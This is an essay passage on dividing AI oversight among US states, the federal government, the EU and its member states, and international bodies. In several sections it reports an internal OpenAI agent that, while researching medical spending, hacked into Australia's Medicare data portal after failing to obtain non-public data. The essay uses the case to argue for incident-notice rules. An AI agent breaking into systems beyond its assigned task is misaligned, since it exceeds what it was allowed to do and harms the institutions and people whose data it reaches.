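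States can also be well placed to oversee national risks. Developing a frontier model creates such risks, which the governors assign to Washington, but several leading developers are headquartered in California. The state can reach them more easily than most national governments can. If it collects their safety frameworks and incident reports competently, Congress has no reason under subsidiarity to take over that job, however far the risks extend.

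The governors divide the work mainly by type of risk, but it would be better to divide it by function as well. States can keep disclosure rules and whistleblower protections even for the most dangerous models. But the state laws rely on disclosure, audits and fines, and no state has yet shown that it could halt a dangerous training run in time, so a temporary federal power to do so is easy to justify. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency halting powers almost immediately, although most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

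### The case for a single national rule

Businesses complain most about the cost of following different rules. The best evidence is the comparison in *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) of Colorado's new law with California's rules on automated decisions, both of which take effect on the same day. Suppose a small charity uses software to rank job applicants, and a manager reads the rankings before choosing. Colorado's law probably applies, because it covers organisations of any size and any tool that has more than a trivial influence on the decision. California's rules don't apply, because they cover only businesses that are larger or deal heavily in personal data, and only systems that replace human judgement.

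A large lender with a fully automated system would have to comply with both California's and Colorado's rules. It would have to tell Californians in advance how the system works and offer them either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person. In Colorado, it would have to explain the system's role to people it turned down and let them correct wrong data.

This shows that the rules differ, but not that the difference is expensive. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objected to Colorado's draft rules partly because they differ from those of other governments. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, also complained that the state had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs. The complaint is fair, but anyone who wants to replace fifty sets of rules with one needs the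 same estimate. Some of the differences are also deliberate. Colorado chose to cover small employers and California chose to exempt them, so a single rule would have to override one state's choice.

The cost argument is weaker for frontier developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the state laws an emerging patchwork, while DWT says the three frontier laws amount to a national standard in practice. DWT's description fits those laws better, since their definitions and core duties are nearly the same and few companies are large enough to face the heaviest duties.

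Illinois lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). No large developer is likely to give that up, so people in Texas get rules from legislatures they can't vote for. This is a serious objection to a national standard written by three states, because self-government is one of the main reasons to prefer oversight at lower levels.

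How seriously a state's rule affects people in other states depends on what it requires. When California makes a developer publish its safety framework, Texans lose very little and can read the framework too. If California required its own approval before any release, it could delay a useful medical model for the whole country. Congress should make a decision like that, because it is the only legislature that all the affected Americans elect.

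National security is the best argument for federal oversight of AI. The federal government runs the intelligence agencies and deals with foreign governments, and an AI agent can cause trouble abroad, as when an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal. Illinois has put its emergency management agency in charge of its AI law. That agency can receive an incident report within 72 hours, but it can't do much about a hostile government that has stolen a model. These concerns support federal testing, intelligence-sharing and emergency powers, but they don't support abolishing state whistleblower protections, which may be how Washington first hears of a problem.

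### The case for leaving room to the states

The simplest argument for state action is that Congress hasn't acted. By 17 September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The added-value test should compare the states with the federal oversight that exists or that Congress is about to create, because an ideal federal agency will always look better. If Congress pre-empted the state laws without passing rules of its own, it would end the oversight states now provide without replacing it.

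The White House has been more active than Congress. Hashim and colleagues write that a White House body has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, and that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. But no statute requires that approach, so a later president could drop it, leaving the state laws as the only binding rules of their kind.

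States can also experiment with policy. Jobin, Güttel and colleagues (2021), in *AI Federalism*, a study of AI policy in the German states, cite the argument that a wrong choice is easier to reverse in one state than in a whole country. Colorado seems to be an example, since it passed a broad law, reconsidered and replaced it without subjecting the rest of the country to it. But the first law never took effect, so nobody learned whether it would have reduced discrimination. Researchers may learn more from Illinois, where audits start in 2028, by checking whether the audits uncover problems that developers' own reports missed.

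The argument from closeness to harm is plausible but has the least evidence so far. Someone denied a flat by an algorithm can complain more easily to a state agency than to a new office in the Commerce Department. Colorado's rights to an explanation and a correction suit that person's problem well, but they don't begin until January and the court case may delay enforcement, so nobody yet knows how many people will use them.

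On balance, the evidence supports a federal floor for frontier models, together with a federal power to halt them in an emergency. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate for such a floor and urged Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". To reduce duplication, Congress could adopt the states' own solution and let a developer meet an equivalent state duty by complying with the federal one. That would remove a lot of paperwork and still leave states free to act if the federal standard proved weak.

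### What a school district can control

Local governments face the same questions. In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the country limited their students' use of generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students.

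A district is well placed to make this decision. It controls the devices and accounts it gives students, the software it buys, and how teachers set and mark work. Most of the effects also fall on its own students. The two districts have chosen different limits, which is reasonable when the evidence is so thin. A Stanford review found that only 52 of 1,686 papers were studies that could test cause and effect, according to Education Week's November article *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple*. A state or federal education department could help by paying researchers to compare the districts.

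The district's control mostly ends when students go home. It can tell a twelve-year-old not to use a chatbot for an essay, but it can't stop her from using one on her own phone, and it has no say in what the chatbot tells her about self-harm. It also can't inspect the model or make the company check her age. Colorado's chatbot law addresses these matters by requiring operators to have a protocol for suicide and self-harm and to protect teenagers from sexual content and simulated emotional dependence. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* adds that operators will have to report to his office every year. A district doesn't have the legal authority or the staff to regulate operators this way.

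States sometimes block local AI rules. SB 53 overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 that deal specifically with how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to the bill summary on CalMatters. That is easy to defend, because no city could check such a developer's work. DWT describes the Illinois law more broadly, as a ban on local governments regulating AI. If courts read it that way, it could stop a city from requiring local employers to audit their hiring software, even though cities are well able to do this.

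A large school district also has influence because companies want its business. New York City can refuse to buy a tutoring program until the seller shows how it handles children's data and how often it gives wrong answers. A rural district with 600 students can't bargain like that, but its state could negotiate one contract with good terms and let every district decide whether to use it.

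## Dividing oversight between the EU and its member states

The EU treaties, unlike the American Constitution, contain a subsidiarity clause, so the EU had to give reasons before it regulated AI. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run power grids. It also regulates general-purpose models, which companies build into many different products. The Act assigns almost every oversight function to a particular body, and a 2026 amendment moved some of these functions from national authorities to Brussels.

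### The EU's reasons for acting

The EU has no general power to legislate on AI safety. Most of the AI Act rests on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows measures that improve the single market. The 2026 amendment has the same basis, as Niestadt (2026) notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Article 16, on data protection, supports a few provisions that limit how police use live face recognition and similar tools, sort people by biometric data, and predict who will commit a crime.

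Article 114 raises the problem Davies described, because no member state can create one set of rules for the whole market, however well it could deal with the harms.

In its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission gave several reasons why action by member states alone would not be enough. AI systems often rely on large and varied data, and they can be part of any product that circulates in the single market. Different national rules would obstruct trade, create legal uncertainty, slow the uptake of AI and fail to protect people's safety and rights across the EU. The Commission added that only common action could protect Europe's digital sovereignty and shape global rules.

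The trade argument rests mostly on a wish for uniform rules, since the cost of differing national rules would disappear if the EU were a single country. That cost is real, but in 2021 it was largely a forecast. The Act's recitals, which set out its reasons, mention only that certain states had "explored" national rules. The argument about global rules is weaker, since under the Edinburgh guidelines a wish to present a single position abroad is not enough to justify EU action.

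The argument about protection is better, because a careless check in one state exposes people elsewhere. A product that one state lets onto the market can usually be sold in the other 26. That justifies a common minimum for products that cross borders, but it doesn't justify stopping a state from protecting its own residents more strictly. Yet the Act generally prevents states from adding restrictions unless it expressly allows them. It does let them pass laws on workplace AI that are more favourable to workers.

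The case for EU oversight is strongest for general-purpose models, because a model's dangerous capabilities are much the same in every country and one evaluation can serve all 27 member states. The Commission did not make this case in 2021, because its proposal had no rules for such models. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, added them during negotiations. The finished Act's only recital on subsidiarity repeats the treaty test without offering evidence, so the EU's powers over these models have less written justification than its other powers over AI.

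### Who does what

In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, Marcelin (2026) describes a hybrid system. The Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office, while national authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems.

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Writing technical standards | European standardisation organisations, at the Commission's request |
| Checking most stand-alone high-risk systems before sale | The company that makes them |
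| Checking some biometric systems, and products that already needed an outside check | Independent assessment bodies, which national authorities approve |
| Supervising general-purpose models | The AI Office |
| Supervising AI systems on the market | National market surveillance authorities, except where the AI Office has taken over |
| Enforcing fundamental rights | Existing national bodies, such as equality and data protection authorities |
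| Overseeing military and national security uses | National governments, outside the Act |

A company that makes hiring software will check its product against the Act's requirements and declare that it complies. No outsider has to approve the product first, but a national authority can later demand documents, evaluate the system and impose a fine. This division is reasonable because the company knows the system best and the authority can punish it for a false declaration.

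Standards bodies have more influence than their place in the table suggests. The law presumes that a company following an official harmonised standard meets the corresponding legal requirement, so the standard largely determines how much testing for bias is enough. Subsidiarity is little help in judging this arrangement, because Article 5(3) does not cover private organisations.

The EU treaties do not confer power over national security on the EU, so the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption did not depend on a finding that governments handle these risks well. If a defence ministry stored a dangerous model carelessly, people in other countries could be harmed, but the Act would not apply.

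The Act's rule on police use of live face recognition is a better-designed compromise. It bans the practice in public places except for a few serious purposes, such as searching for a missing person. Each state decides whether to permit even those uses, and may adopt stricter rules. This guarantees people a minimum level of protection everywhere while leaving national parliaments a choice.

### What moved to Brussels in 2026

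Parliament approved the amendment, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates the AI Office's exclusive competence from 2 August.

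The original Act let the AI Office supervise an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made that power exclusive and extended it to companies in the same corporate group. It also gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of AI systems that are part of, or qualify as, a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

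| AI system | Who supervises its provider | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring tool that a start-up builds on another company's model | National authority | Different developers |
| Hiring tool that the model's own developer sells | AI Office | Same developer |
| Chatbot inside a very large online platform | AI Office | Part of the platform |
| Diagnostic system in a medical device, from the model's developer | National authority | Exception for regulated products |
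| Power-grid control system, from the model's developer | National authority | Exception for critical infrastructure |

Other exceptions cover systems for the administration of justice and certain systems from police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. In all these cases national authorities supervise the systems, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The exceptions apply only where the AI Office's competence comes from a shared developer, and not to AI in the largest platforms.

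Whether the AI Office or a national authority is responsible depends mostly on which company built the system and has little to do with where the harm falls. Suppose two hiring tools each reject an applicant because of their age. The AI Office might supervise the developer of one tool, while a national authority supervises the developer of the other. In both cases a national authority supervises the employer, unless the employer belongs to the developer's group. Leaving employers to national authorities works well, because the AI Office can study the model while an authority closer to the applicant examines how the employer used it.

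The AI Office now has strong powers over the systems it supervises. It can order a company to hand over information and give access to its systems. Its inspectors can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary. The AI Office can also make a company's commitments binding. For most breaches, it can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company that refuses to cooperate may also have to pay up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

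The Commission gained similar powers over models on the same day. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) shows that the Act applies to companies that sell in the EU, wherever they are based. But the right to enter premises applies only within the EU, and most leading developers are American. For them, the threat of losing the European market will probably matter more than inspections.

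For now the AI Office has few rules to enforce against hiring tools. The Omnibus postponed the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, if the system is meant for this or lacks adequate safeguards. The AI Office would handle the case if xAI's own image generator broke the ban, whereas in the United States xAI is fighting the state of Minnesota over a similar law. Central enforcement makes sense here because the remedy is a change to one product that people use in all 27 EU countries.

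### The Commission's two sentences on subsidiarity

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that led to the amendment, gives the required statement on subsidiarity in two sentences. The Commission wrote that because the Act "was adopted at EU level", amendments "need to be made at EU level".

The Commission is right that only the EU can amend an EU law, but this doesn't settle whether the EU or national authorities should supervise AI. An EU law can leave supervision with national authorities, as the original Act mostly did. The Commission's reasoning would imply that no amendment to an EU law could breach subsidiarity, however much power it moved from member states to the EU.

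The Commission also did not carry out an impact assessment, because it considered the changes technical and saw no options worth comparing. One obvious alternative was an arrangement like the "one-stop shop" in the EU's data protection law, through which national authorities must cooperate in cross-border cases. Applying this to AI systems would have been a lighter intervention. According to Niestadt, the Commission's own guidance calls for an impact assessment whenever it has a choice between policy options.

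Elsewhere in the proposal, the Commission did give a practical reason. Its consultations had found delays in designating national authorities and assessment bodies, and a lack of standards and guidance. It listed central oversight among the measures to address these problems. When it published the proposal in November 2025, the designation of national authorities was three and a half months late, and most of the rules they were meant to enforce were not due to apply for more than eight months.

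The national authorities' delays also don't explain how the Omnibus divides oversight. The same authorities still oversee the start-up's hiring tool and the medical device, and if their delays were the real problem, it would be strange to leave them in charge of critical infrastructure.

The final text offers better reasons. The AI Office already supervises the models, so it makes sense for the same officials to examine products that developers build on their own models. The Commission also enforces other EU rules against the largest platforms, and Parliament and the Council wanted it to apply all these rules coherently. They also cite the systems' reach and potential for large and complex harms. These are plausible arguments that EU oversight adds value, particularly in testing and technical investigation. But they don't show that national authorities would have failed, and none of the Omnibus's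 47 recitals addresses subsidiarity.

The added-value argument also depends on whether the AI Office can do the work. The Commission estimated that the Office's new tasks would need 53 full-time posts, 15 of which could be filled by moving existing staff. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people shortly before enforcement began. The Omnibus requires adequate resources for the AI Office but leaves the amount to the budget process. By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

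### What if the AI Office does nothing?

Two data protection bodies examined the proposal in January 2026. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. In their press release, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) asked lawmakers to define the AI Office's supervisory role clearly in the operative part of the law.

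The EDPB and EDPS acknowledged that centralisation has benefits but doubted that a duty of "active cooperation" would protect national authorities' ability to act independently, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. They worried most that national authorities might be unable to act when the AI Office had not acted or did not intend to, according to Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

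The final law addresses some of these objections. It lists the exceptions in its operative part and confirms that the EDPS supervises AI used by EU institutions. The two bodies had wanted to preserve that role, according to eucrim's *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*. A national authority that suspects a breach can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and within four months the AI Office must either announce that it will use its powers or explain why it won't. The AI Office must also pass on reports of serious incidents to the authority in the provider's country.

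But if the AI Office declines, the national authority can't take over the case under the AI Act. It may have other laws to use, and bodies that protect fundamental rights keep their existing powers. Still, four months is a long time for someone when fake nude images of them are spreading online. It would be better to let a national authority suspend a product on its own market until the AI Office decides. The AI Office could still lead the investigation, and the Act could protect some people even if the Office did not act.

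The two bodies also wanted stronger guarantees of the AI Office's independence, according to MediaLaws' *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*. The concern is reasonable because the Act requires national authorities to work independently and without bias, whereas the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also promotes Europe's AI industry.

### Late authorities, and what they prove

The member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the assessment bodies. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reported that most of them were behind schedule a week before the deadline. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute found that as of 17 June 2026, only nine of the 27 states had designated both authorities, 12 had made partial progress, and six had designated neither.

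The delay is less alarming than it first appears. Spain created a dedicated AI supervisory agency in 2023 but counts as partial because its notifying authority existed only in a draft law. Cyprus, Malta and Lithuania had finished, while Austria and Belgium had appointed nobody. That pattern looks more like slow politics than a simple shortage of money or experts, and the Commission can address slow politics by taking a state to the EU's Court of Justice. All 27 states had named the bodies that protect fundamental rights, and those bodies matter a great deal to a job applicant who has suffered discrimination.

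Naming an authority doesn't ensure that it can do the job. The Future of Life Institute's *The AI Act* counts 88 national responsibilities, and small countries have to staff them just as large ones do.

Ireland designated 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities, an arrangement that an August editorial in The Irish Times (2026) described as a distributed regulatory model. Regulators that already know a sector can use that knowledge to judge how companies in it use AI. However, 15 bodies, rather than one, need AI experts, and members of the public may not know where to complain. Ireland planned a national AI office to coordinate the 15 bodies. Cyprus instead gave all the main roles to its Commissioner of Communications.

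Most countries are following Ireland's approach. In September, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) classified 67% of 30 European countries as spreading enforcement across existing regulators and 26.7% as centralising it. Some of these classifications reflect plans, since the centralised group includes Austria, Belgium and Estonia, none of which had appointed an authority in June.

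None of this yet proves that the states cannot do the job. The rules for high-risk systems have not begun to apply, so no authority has had the chance to enforce them. Good evidence that the states cannot do it would be unanswered complaints, or unlawful systems that stayed on sale after an authority knew about them. A forecast of failure is not enough here, because the harm can be reversed, as when an employer reconsiders a rejected applicant. The EU level was late too. The Omnibus attributes the postponement to missing standards and guidance as well as to missing national authorities.

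Uneven enforcement could become a stronger argument for EU action than delay. In *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, the legal scholar Schrepel (2026) mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half apply the AI Act. He concludes that the enforcement of national rules is now a bigger test for the single market than the rules themselves. Who is affected by weak enforcement depends on the function. If one country's market surveillance is weak, its own residents suffer much of the harm. But if its notifying authority approves an incompetent assessment body, that body's certificates are valid across the EU, so everyone depends on the least careful country. The Act already lets the Commission investigate assessment bodies whose competence is in doubt, which addresses this problem without replacing the national authorities.

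The Catholic version of subsidiarity would require the EU to help national authorities before taking over any of their work. The postponement helps in one way, by giving the authorities 16 more months to prepare for stand-alone high-risk systems, but applicants wait longer for protection. A scientific panel can also advise national authorities on request, though the states may have to pay. The Omnibus lets the AI Office borrow experts from national authorities with their agreement, but doesn't give them a similar claim on the Office's staff. The EU could start by making expert advice free for the smallest authorities and lending them investigators.

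If a state still had no working authority in December 2027, the Commission would have a good case for supervising high-risk systems in that state alone until it had an authority able to do the work. John Paul II's "substitute function" has the same limits. The Omnibus instead moved supervision of a whole class of systems to Brussels for all 27 states, including those that had met their obligations, and set no date for returning it.

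## What needs an international body

When the EU takes over an oversight function, it uses powers that its members gave it by treaty. Outside the EU, usually no international body has such powers, even when a company in one country causes harm in another. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then hacked into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

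The Australian government did not find out until September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that this was far too late (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). National governments could have prevented most of the delay without an international body.

### Where the three months went

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

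| Delay | Length | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI documented it | Up to 54 days | A duty on developers to search their records |
| From then until OpenAI's first email to Australia | At least 29 days | A deadline for telling those affected |
| From that email until the prime minister's office knew | Nine days | Better procedures in Canberra |

OpenAI sent its email to an address where the public can report security problems to Services Australia, which runs Medicare. Staff noticed it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Auditors found that over seven years the agency had reported 117 of 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator 50 days or more after learning of them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

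Australia could fix its own procedures on its own authority. It could also require any developer that sells AI services there to report unauthorised access to Australian systems within days. That rule would have to cover internal models as well as products on sale, because the agent ran on an internal model that lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public ones, as Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) notes. The United States could help by requiring its developers to notify foreign victims. California, New York and Illinois already require incident reports, but to the state rather than to victims.

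Enforcement would then depend on the company's cooperation. OpenAI cooperated once the breach was public, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*). If the company had refused, Australia would probably have needed American help to get the agent's records. Both countries belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which lets states ask each other for electronic evidence. But the convention applies to criminal investigations, and it is unclear whether anyone commits a crime when an AI agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to attack.

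An agreement between states would therefore mainly have added a way to get evidence from an unwilling company abroad and protection for countries with less influence than Australia. A developer has good commercial reasons to answer the Australian government, but few to answer the government of a country where it earns almost nothing, and that government might never hear of a similar breach.

Compensation for AI harms that cross borders is another weak point. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that legal scholars have paid too little attention to who is liable for such harms, and predicts that they will become more frequent and severe.

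### Subsidiarity above the state

In international law, the traditional test of who should decide is whether states have consented. That test is easy to apply, but Jachtenfuchs and Krisch point out that it gives states no guidance on which powers they should hand over. It also becomes less useful as an institution moves away from what its members first agreed.

They call subsidiarity weak if any advantage of acting at a higher level can justify doing so, and strong if only a serious reason can, such as a grave spillover. They recommend the strong version as the general rule for global institutions, because these are remote from the people they affect and countries want different things. Under this rule, neither greater efficiency nor the fact that a problem crosses a border is enough to justify global action.

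They lower the threshold for international security and the environment, where one country can directly harm another, but only for measures directly related to that harm. The lower threshold would cover a duty to report the Medicare breach, but not rules on how Australia designs its health portals. Hiring software mostly stays under the strong version.

Governments have little need for subsidiarity while each can veto a decision. It becomes useful once an international body can act by majority or use its own discretion, so states should write the limits on that body's powers into its founding treaty. Jachtenfuchs and Krisch doubt that subsidiarity will become a general principle of international law soon. It is well established in European human rights law but has much less influence in international security.

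Powerful states tend to support subsidiarity only when it suits them. Rich countries resisted deference to national decisions in investment disputes while most claims were against developing countries, and became more open to it when they faced claims themselves. The countries that host frontier developers could likewise favour strict international rules, then argue for national control when inspectors ask to visit their own laboratories.

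In *Pacem in Terris*, published in 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis, Pope John XXIII went further than most governments would. He argued that some problems had outgrown individual states and needed a public authority with worldwide reach. Applying subsidiarity, he said this authority should deal with problems too grave, vast or urgent for states to solve and leave their other functions to them. Its main purpose would be to create conditions in which states, citizens and intermediate bodies could do their own work more securely. He also thought that nations had to consent to it, because people would suspect that an authority imposed by the strongest countries served those countries' interests.

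Benedict XVI repeated the call in *Caritas in Veritate* in 2009, during the financial crisis. He wanted a world political authority that could make states comply with its decisions. He also wanted global governance to have several layers, so that it would not produce "a dangerous universal power of a tyrannical nature".

On this view, a world AI body should spend much of its effort strengthening national regulators. Training investigators in small countries would fit subsidiarity better than licensing every model from one office. Neither pope explained how to get the consent of a powerful state that does not want outside oversight.

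### Complementarity: acting only when a state won't or can't

The International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide, war crimes and other grave crimes, follows a rule much like subsidiarity, called complementarity. Under Article 17 of its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, the Court must leave a case to any state with jurisdiction that is investigating or prosecuting it, unless that state is unwilling or unable to do so genuinely. The Court can also take a case if no state is acting.

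Under the treaty, a state is unwilling if its proceedings are meant to shield the suspect, drag on without justification, or lack independence. It is unable if its justice system has collapsed or is unavailable, so that the state cannot get hold of the suspect or the evidence.

The judges apply the rule case by case, which let the Court keep one Libyan case without taking over the country's criminal justice system. In 2013 they left the former intelligence chief, Abdullah al-Senussi, to the Libyan courts but kept the case against Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, partly because a militia was holding him and the government couldn't get him transferred.

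States could adapt the rule to AI in four steps:

1. An international body learns of a serious incident or a dangerous training run and notifies the developer's home state.
2. The home state has a short, fixed time to show that a named authority is dealing with it and has the evidence it needs.
3. If the state shows this, the body stands back but may check again later.
4. If it doesn't, the body may investigate, publish its findings and use whatever halting power the treaty gives it.

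The deadlines would have to be much shorter than the Court's. A state normally has a month to tell the Court's prosecutor that it is already investigating, and a training run could finish in that time. "Unable" would also need a different meaning. The Court deals with crimes after they happen, whereas a regulator that fails to stop a model from escaping may not get a second chance. States would therefore have to prove their ability in advance, through exercises that outsiders can watch.

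Whether a state is "unwilling" would be harder to judge. A regulator that clears its country's leading developer without reading the logs is probably shielding it, but few international officials would want to say so about a great power. The Court could also be too quick to find that a state has failed, because it makes that decision itself and central institutions tend to protect central authority. An AI treaty could give that decision to a panel separate from the inspectors.

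The Court's record also shows how limited an international body can be. It has no police and relies on states to make arrests, and the United States, China and Russia are not members.

### Putting five functions through the test

Shared scientific assessment is the easiest function to justify at the international level. A large country can assess the evidence on AI risks for itself, but many small ones cannot, and an assessment written for one government can serve the rest at little extra cost. Agreement may be difficult, though. IAPS's *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* observes that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change, and more closely tied to national interests. An international panel may settle on wording that no government objects to, so governments should keep their own scientists and treat the panel's reports as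 advice.

Technical standards need sorting. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, compared nine areas of AI policy using four factors. They considered whether harms cross borders, whether companies can escape rules by moving, whether some governments lack capacity, and whether national rules need to work together. They found strong benefits from international action on these areas:

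- oversight of companies that supply computing power
- content provenance, meaning records of where a piece of media came from
- model evaluations
- incident monitoring
- risk management protocols

The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, data provenance, the distribution of chips, and reducing bias. So a marking for synthetic audio is a good subject for an international standard, while a test for age discrimination in hiring software is a much weaker one. The fourth factor needs care because a wish for compatible rules can become a wish for identical ones, the problem Davies identified in the EU. A standards body doesn't need enforcement powers, since national laws can refer to its standards.

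Nuclear safety has a good precedent for notifying other countries of AI incidents. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly until a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Within five months, states had agreed a convention that requires a country to notify others when an accident on its territory may send significant radiation across their borders. National law is not enough because the country with the information may have strong reasons to hide it. The treaty makes the commitment mutual and provides a list of contacts, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already existed, passes the information on. An AI version could require developers to report to their home government and the affected one at the same time.

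The main difficulty is deciding which incidents to handle internationally. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, argue that thresholds can identify the incidents that need cross-border coordination. But this works only if it is clear what an incident is and who has which data at each stage. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes a shared risk scale modelled on the one for nuclear accidents.

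A severity scale alone would have done little for Australia, because a breach that exposed no patient records would probably score near the bottom. Two thresholds would be better. Any unauthorised access to another country's government systems should trigger a notice to that country, while only a severe or spreading incident should trigger a joint response.

Verification is the hardest function to carry out without international agreement. Suppose several countries agree not to train models above a certain capability until they have better safeguards. Each can restrain its own developers, but none can see whether the others are doing the same, and fear of being cheated may keep all of them from complying.

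Verification may not require a global agency. Under a treaty signed in 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union each used their own inspectors to check that the other was destroying its missiles. If two countries hosted nearly all the relevant developers, they could inspect each other's data centres in a similar way. Other countries would have to trust the results, which is a good reason to add neutral inspectors. States would first need to agree on a limit, and inspectors should check only compliance with that limit, leaving matters such as privacy to national authorities.

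In an emergency, the developer and its home government can act much faster than an international body, so the first power to stop a model should stay with them. An international body could pass on warnings and coordinate action if copies of the model had spread to several countries. It could also have a temporary power to halt a model when the home state fails to act, under a rule like complementarity. That power would be useful only if the state had agreed beforehand to comply with the body's orders.

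### One institution or several

Early proposals were often for a single global AI agency modelled on those for nuclear energy or aviation. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the search for a single body had faded by March 2024, and many people expected overlapping institutions instead. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) had already divided the work among four possible bodies. One would build scientific consensus, another would set and monitor standards, a third would spread access to the technology, and the last would carry out safety research.

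*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of international institutions to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of a single body. One advantage is influence. The World Trade Organization is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Separate institutions can also undermine each other. For example, the treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged the use of HFCs, potent greenhouse gases, as substitutes for the chemicals it was phasing out. Separate institutions also cost more, because each needs its own AI experts, and small countries and charities can't afford to attend every meeting.

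A central body has its own problems, including slow negotiations. Nineteen countries took eight months to agree a 26% cut in tariffs in 1947, while the 125 parties to the trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree a 38% cut. AI negotiations could be even slower, because a few states and companies hold most of the technology and expertise. A single body also lets lobbyists concentrate their efforts in one place, although powerful companies and states can afford to lobby several bodies. And if a flagship institution failed publicly, it could discredit better proposals that came later.

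Cihon and colleagues also describe a trade-off between an agreement's breadth (how many states join) and its depth (how much they promise). Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement kept its legal obligations light so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. Separate agreements can avoid some of this difficulty because a state can accept one and refuse another, but they also let it choose the weakest forum. Developed countries did this when they moved intellectual property from a UN trade body to institutions they preferred. Campaigners used the same tactic for better ends when they took the proposed landmine ban out of the stalled UN talks.

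Cihon and colleagues conclude that design matters more than the choice between one body and many, and that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. Their evidence comes mostly from trade and the environment, so it is only a rough guide to AI. But the breadth problem is a good reason to keep the five functions separate. Science and incident notice require little of each country and work best when nearly every country takes part. Verification requires a lot, but only from the few countries where dangerous development is possible. A single treaty would have to set one membership and one level of commitment for all five functions.

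The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that international coordination limits sovereignty, reduces experimentation with regulation and can require long negotiations. These drawbacks count against an international body under the added-value test, even when national governments clearly fall short.

### What exists in December 2026

No existing international institution can inspect a frontier developer or halt a training run.

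| Institution | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | Publish assessments by 40 independent experts | Its reports may inform policy but not prescribe it |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Bring governments and others together every year | Cannot make binding rules |
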